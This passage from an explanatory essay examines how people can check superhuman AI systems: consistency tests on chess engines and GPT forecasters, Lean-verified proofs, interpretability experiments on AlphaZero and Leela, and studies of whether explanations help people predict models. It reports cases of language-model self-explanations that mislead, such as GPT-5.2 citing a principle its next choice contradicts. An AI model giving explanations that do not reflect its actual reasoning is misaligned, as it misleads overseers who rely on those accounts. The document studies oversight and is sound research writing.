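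Leela usually passed these consistency tests. Its rating changed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, in 0.09% of 200,000 tests that rotated or reflected the position, 0.03% of 400,000 that played the recommended move and 0.01% of 400,000 that played a forced move. Swapping sides caused a change that large in less than 0.01% of positions. A few failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move was played, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to deliver checkmate.

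More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Eight times as many visits cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that produce the largest contradictions. With 1,600 visits, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed on some positions in every check.

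The forecasting experiment used two OpenAI language models that are now several generations old, and neither was a superhuman forecaster. The questions were about events that hadn't happened yet. The team checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, and whether rewording a question left the forecast unchanged. They also asked for forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. Finally, they checked whether the forecasts followed Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The table gives the share of questions with a violation above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

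| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because Fluri and colleagues took a square root when they scored the Bayes check, so a gap of only 0.04 between the two products counts as a violation of 0.2. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording check.

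Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its violations on the check that compares those two answers from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its violations on the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. Training a system to pass the known checks may therefore not make it more coherent elsewhere.

In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from a real dataset, and the team then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Another model predicted whether cases at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

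If the rule is sound, one contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, no matter how it was found or how rare such contradictions are. Passing the checks proves much less, because a useless system can also pass them. A chess program that rates every position as a draw would pass all four, and a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question would never contradict itself on opposites, rewording or Bayes' rule.

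Fluri and colleagues conclude that such failures are a major barrier to trusting current models with critical decisions. That seems right for the language models but a bit strong for Leela, at least as a reason to prefer a human, since Leela makes these errors and still beats everyone. The checks find errors that can't be seen in a winning record, but they don't show how much harm those errors do or whether a person would make fewer.

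### Proofs that a machine can check

For some problems, a system can supply evidence that its answer is correct, and a simple program can check that evidence. The main example is mathematical proof. People and AI systems can write theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

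If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they meant to state. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true but uninformative because no such primes exist. Ordinary symbols can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. Readers also have to check that the author hasn't added an axiom.

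Two OpenAI announcements in autumn 2026 tested this on a large scale. On 8 September the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which claims to solve a problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and OpenAI's unreleased model produced an argument that it can. According to company figures quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, the AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to write it in Lean and verify it.

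Someone who wants to know whether the proof solves the prize problem can skip most of it, but needs to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it and compare them with the official problem. The statement has to give the correct equations, specify how smooth the starting flow is and whether an outside force acts on the fluid, and define what counts as breaking down. If any of these is wrong, the theorem could be correct but address a different problem. Such differences are easy to miss when the work is known only secondhand. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company learned only after finishing its own proof that theirs concerned a related set of equations, with an outside force.

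That September article also reported that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, still describes the solution as controversial. Part of the controversy is about credit, which Lean cannot settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

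### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, nearly all of them the unreleased model's own work, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Picking out the successes would cast doubt on test scores, as it did for the developer with 20 systems, but the number of failed attempts makes no difference to a proof that Lean has checked.

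But Lean has checked only some of them. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For the others, the selection does matter, because a wrong argument that looks right can also be selected. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI warned of possible problems in the results without a Lean version. The company promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

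Within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A sign error in one paper invalidated an argument and affected two related papers. Lean would have rejected that step if anyone had formalized it. OpenAI says its own audit caught the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version.

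Many of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". If a paper like that comes with a Lean proof, and someone has checked the formal statement, mathematicians can rely on the theorem in their own proofs even if none of them understands why it is true. But they usually want more from a proof than the answer, such as a technique that works on other problems, and a successful Lean check doesn't provide that.

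Lean also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, corrected him. "Open" on that list meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

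### Where a checker exists

A checker of this kind lets people use a system they don't understand, because they can verify each answer without relying on the system's past record, aims or method. This works for theorems, and for puzzles whose solutions are hard to find and easy to verify. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying. The difficulty of checking depends on the exact claim, though. Checking that a delivery route is under 100 kilometres takes a minute, but checking that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one.

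Engineers have proved that a few substantial programs, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, meet their formal specifications. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that such a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may meet conditions the description left out. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

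Proving things about a neural network itself is harder still. Fluri and colleagues point out that even confirming that small changes to an input never change a network's answer is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Lean only had to check OpenAI's proofs, not the model that wrote them, and verifying one proof doesn't guarantee that the model's next answer will be correct.

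Most of the work people want from AI has no such checker. A weather forecast can be compared with the next day's weather, but that only adds another trial to the count. A doctor can sometimes confirm the reading of a scan with a biopsy, but no series of logical steps proves from the pixels that a patient has cancer. Nobody has a complete formal definition of safe driving. Verification can also be too slow for driving, since a mathematical proof can take 17 hours to verify and a decision to brake has to be made in a fraction of a second.

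## Experiments that look inside chess programs

Even when a neural network gives an answer without a proof, anyone with a copy of it can record every number it calculates, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Chess is convenient for these experiments because strong programs can check which moves are good and players have had centuries to name the features of a position that matter. For safety, the main question is whether the experiments help people predict what a program will do.

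### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for familiar chess ideas inside AlphaZero, which had trained without human games. The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied only its neural network, without the search.

In this study, a concept is any rule that turns a position into a number. One of the simplest gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score how safe a king is or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers took many of these rules from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program with a scoring formula written by hand, and wrote another 116 themselves.

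AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, and each layer ends in 16,384 numbers, its activations. A linear probe tries to calculate the value of a concept from the activations of a single layer:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, and the w's and b are constants chosen to bring the estimates as close as possible to the concept's true values. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns this sum into a probability. The team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They penalised large weights (the w's), which pushes most of them to zero, so each probe relied on a small share of the activations.

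The probe is deliberately simple. The board already contains all the information about a position, so a complicated enough formula could work out king safety by itself, and we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success. A weighted sum can't compute much by itself, so if it predicts a concept better from a layer's activations than from the raw board, as it did for many concepts, the network has put the information into a form that is easier to read.

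The accuracy of the probe's estimates is measured by r², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² passed 0.75 after ten layers. At 0.75, a quarter of the variation is unexplained, so the probe's typical error is still about half as large as the error from always guessing the average.

The team ran the same probes on copies of the network saved during a million training steps. The probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score from the earliest copies. Their accuracy began to rise after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. For many other concepts, accuracy rose sharply from around 32,000 steps, just as AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was changing quickly. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who would win mostly tracked the value of the pieces on each side, and king safety and mobility became important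 only later. A second training run produced much the same sequence.

Some concepts remained hard to predict from the network's activations, especially concepts about pawns. A low r² may mean that the network doesn't calculate the concept, spreads it over too many activations for a sparse probe, or values it differently from Stockfish. The probe's errors sometimes indicate the cause. Among its most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's score, 12 were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for that, because its search plays out exchanges of pieces before applying the formula, whereas AlphaZero's network has to evaluate the position as it stands.

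High scores are ambiguous too, because a probe can pick up something that merely tends to accompany a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation. The probes also don't predict AlphaZero's moves. Someone who reads from the activations that a king is unsafe still doesn't know whether the program will defend it or attack somewhere else.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

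A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ones that players had not. Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looks for a list of weights v that separates them:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activations at some point along the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activations at the same point along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding the results, as a probe does. The method picks the v with the smallest total weight for which the inequality holds at every step. If a plan works by preventing something, the team reverses the inequality. The resulting v measures something that the preferred line has more of, though nobody yet knows what.

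Most of these candidates are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, which favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and checked whether it agreed with the final one more often on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

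The novelty filter used activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in human games. A concept passed if the main patterns in AlphaZero's set could reproduce v more accurately than those in the human set. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

"Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, which doesn't prove that no human has thought of it. One concept that passed this test involved a bishop move that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, which weakens their king's defences. Schut and colleagues note that human players already do this. They think the new element might be a queen sacrifice several moves later that works only because of the weakness.

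Four grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase they chose a move in each puzzle. In the second they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, but no explanation in words. In the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

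The published scores are percentages and don't identify the players. The counts in brackets follow from the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. If the puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few per cent of the time. But answers to four puzzles about one concept aren't independent, and the team says difficulty may have varied. With so few puzzles, a single answer can noticeably change a player's score, and Player 4 improved by only one correct answer.

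The study also had no control group. The team had compared concept training with random training when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. A grandmaster who did might also have improved, by getting used to the format or by learning to take odd-looking moves seriously. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of seeing any AlphaZero analysis.

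The result is modest as a test of prediction, since even after studying, some of the best players in the world chose a different move from AlphaZero more than half the time. This may understate what they learned, because they were looking for the best move rather than guessing AlphaZero's, and their notes often mentioned its move before they chose another. On the bishop concept, one player's score rose from zero to two out of four. On another concept, a player found AlphaZero's pawn advance in the first test but rejected its move in a puzzle from the second.

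### Future moves inside Leela

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the network's calculation. Schut and colleagues did some of this with known concepts and found that pushing AlphaZero's activations in a concept's direction could improve its score on puzzles about that concept.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's network works out future moves internally, before any search begins, or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position. Without search, the network isn't superhuman. A similar but slightly smaller version is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans.

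The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. The team collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a much smaller network didn't, since such puzzles probably require looking ahead. They counted each side's moves separately, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next move is the third.

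Their main tool was activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives the winning move.
2. Change the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the move no longer wins. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with the saved ones.
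4. See how far the probability of the winning move falls.

A large fall means the network was using information stored at that point that differs between the two boards. The team chose changes that altered the large network's preferred move but had little effect on the small network, to avoid measuring only a reaction to an obvious threat.

In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Patching h4 in the middle layers made the knight move much less likely, although the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third move. Across the whole set of puzzles, patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the changed square and the first move's destination, patching the most sensitive other square reduced the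 log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found that a head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect. A simple probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

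This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but the team had picked positions where it was likely to. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% of the collection they started from, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The team also didn't work out the full procedure the network uses to look ahead.

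*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The probe was less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move its accuracy was low, though still better than with an untrained network. Cruz also concludes that the network analyzes more than one line, because disturbing the squares that matter to one line often made it switch to another.

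The mechanism depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the next move was to a different square. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, patching any one head had little effect. Those heads may still matter, because if two of them carry the same information, removing one may change very little. So while a large effect from patching shows that the network used the information, a small effect is weak evidence that it didn't. Probes suggest that the activations contain the opponent's reply, although patching has found no significant direct role for it.

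### Finding the winning move and playing another

Even a large effect does not show what the rest of the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies puzzles where the same Leela network finds the winning move partway through its calculation but then plays a different one.

The researchers read out the network's choice of move after every layer. For layer 9, for example, they ran the network normally up to that point, replaced everything the later layers would add with zeros, and passed the result to the part of the network that picks the move. These intermediate players were weak but not random, and they got stronger with each layer included. The last three layers raised the rating from 1,117 to 2,268.

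The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 general puzzles. In some of the others, an earlier layer produced the solution but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and their figures imply there were about 450. To study them in detail, they applied Jenner and colleagues' selection rules to a much larger collection and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, given the winning first move, assigned each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

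About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in nearly half the winning line ends in checkmate. In 68%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move that neither captures nor gives check. In 97%, the network's own estimate of the player's winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

The network still seemed to look ahead in these positions, since the team got similar results when they repeated the earlier experiments. Patching the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and so did cutting the connection in layer 12. In one puzzle, that cut lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could read the third move with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than before, which the team attributes to the winning move's lower initial probability.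 In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the winning move first after the last round of attention, and ranked another move higher only in the final step of the calculation.

The team thought that a learned preference for safe play might be responsible, where safety means things like protecting one's own king. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written concepts again and calculated, for each layer, the average change in a concept that its choice of moves would produce:

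Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the concept's score. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats in the second-to-last layer worked best, solving 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Random pushes helped far less. The team had calculated the direction of the push from ordinary positions rather than fitting it to the puzzles.

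They conclude that learned preferences for safety override solutions that look-ahead has computed. The preferences clearly matter, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates how much of the problem they explain. The same push also led the network to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to override. Some of the improvement therefore comes from making the network play more aggressively overall, which helps in puzzles because people choose positions that have a hidden winning move. The team also acknowledges that they haven't worked out how the network implements these preferences, and that they tested the cause in only one network.

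The network learns to match the results of search rather than to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training could have taught it to play the safe move in these positions. When they ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. They think the positions probably never came up in training, and that a preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to rare cases where it doesn't. This is a distribution shift, but unlike in CoinRun, the training signal would have been correct if the network had met the new cases.

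A researcher could explain exactly how look-ahead produced a move's score and still predict the wrong move. Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, a sacrifice that scores 2 through look-ahead and a quiet move that scores 1. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the sacrifice gets e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If the last layer then adds 2 to the quiet move's score, the sacrifice drops to about 27% and the network favors the quiet move.

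None of these teams has shown that look-ahead alone decides the move, which would require removing everything else from the network and still getting the same moves. Proposals to check language models for deception by reading their internals have the same problem, because researchers may correctly identify a process that isn't the one that determines the answer.

The work on forgotten puzzles helps somewhat with prediction. Among the general puzzles, 57% of forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones, so the odds that the network forgets a puzzle rather than solving it are nearly four times as high when there is a sacrifice. Sorting the network's failures by type could have revealed a similar pattern from results alone. Checking the network's chosen move against its own estimates of who would win could also have caught most of these errors. Looking inside the network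 also showed where the solution was lost and provided a way to recover many of those moves.

The network plays much worse without its last layer, so removing that layer would not be a good fix. In the full program, search finds most of the forgotten moves if it has enough time, though the last layer makes them take longer to find. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a network deployed without search has no such correction.

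## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a system

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts were in effect taking a test of how well they could predict it. Such tests measure what researchers call simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen a system's explanations can predict its output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines two common versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, then predicts what the system will do with a changed input.

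People often predict correctly without any explanation, because they know the right answer and expect the system to know it too. A fair test therefore measures the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

People can't predict every move of a program that plays better than they do, so a more realistic goal for explanations is to help with a narrower task, such as recognising positions the program will misjudge. Experiments with ordinary users have mostly involved much simpler systems, and even with those, explanations have improved people's predictions inconsistently.

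### A pricing formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of the older studies, reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds a fixed amount for each feature. Some saw the formula, including $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw only the predicted prices. The formula used either two features or eight, and the team chose apartments for which both versions predicted almost the same price.

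In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's price, which they could work out by multiplying. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. On typical apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The team also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds money for each bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

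In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and this disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed most or all of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual, and these results fit that explanation.

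The researchers, however, did use the formula to find the mistake. They saw from it that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment. They were looking for a failure and had time to think about it, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help investigators, but better evidence that users can't be expected to notice a model's errors just because its workings are on the screen.

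### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Earlier researchers had often reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Any explanation that simply made people agree with that AI more often would have looked useful.

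Bansal's team chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people, many of whom failed a screening test. The rest judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

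On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. An invented example shows how this can leave the total unchanged. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and explanations make people 2 points more accurate when it is right and 10 points less accurate when it is wrong. The overall change is

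0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 1.68 − 1.60 = 0.08 points

If the person is there to catch the AI's errors, explanations that help when the AI is right but hurt when it is wrong are a bad trade, and the total doesn't show this. The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were obvious, so participants learned to rely on it less.

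They also tried explanations that gave reasons for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But disagreeing helps only if a person can find the right answer themselves, and people's final answers were not significantly better.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, mostly on traditional AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both report Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary.

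| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The second result is discouraging for human supervision of superhuman systems, at least as a way to raise average accuracy.

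In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The team calls this comparison exploratory because those studies may differ in other ways and the analysis didn't correct for the number of factors tested. The larger gains also don't contradict Bansal's result, because if the AI is better than the person, an explanation that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their score even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

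### Explanations that contain nothing about the model

In the apartment study, the explanation was the model's actual formula. Neural networks have no formula that a person could read, so researchers use separate tools to build explanations, and some of these explanations may not depend on what the network has learned.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. A simple kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model with two inputs,

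f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the map is just the two weights, w₁ and w₂. If training had produced different weights, the map would be different too.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps show what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or progressively through the whole network, and compared the maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what training taught the network. A second test compares the maps of a network trained on correct labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels.

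*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two that Adebayo's team found insensitive to the network. Their maps can still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image, also produces a coherent picture unrelated to a model's decision. Someone who sees an outlined dog may conclude that the network used the dog in its decision, but the same outline would appear even if the network had never learned what a dog is.

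*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that these verdicts depend on the test images. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. So a method that fails on one set of images may still be informative on another. A method that passes may still not help anyone predict the network's next answer, because passing only shows that its maps depend on the network. Outside purpose-built tasks like these, nobody knows what the correct map would be.

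### Asking a language model to explain itself

Language models can explain their answers in words, which are easier to read than a map but may or may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict GPT-4, by then an old model. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a related question. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

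Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. The increase in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from seeing the questions a second time. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an earlier study with a similar result. People found models' explanations convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model.

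The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that didn't determine GPT-4's next answer. Explanations worked best when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question.

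Newer models have produced better results, but with other language models doing the predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in at most two features. The team divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

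normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests it contained information the other model couldn't infer.

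But about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

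These results may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15, but raised the volunteers' accuracy by only 2. The difference may partly be because the models could decline to guess, which lowered their starting scores. Even so, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses.

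Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can often predict a system's outputs without an explanation, which is another problem with using them as stand-ins for people. The researchers asked several models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers someone's profession from a short biography. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the models were right more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a model that always gave the true answer would have scored only 50%. The models must therefore have been making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

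The team then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" to make the stand-ins rely on the explanations. A dummy explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for beat all the real methods. Mayne and colleagues' measure is safer in one respect, because it subtracts the accuracy that predictors reach without an explanation.

### How people respond to a track record

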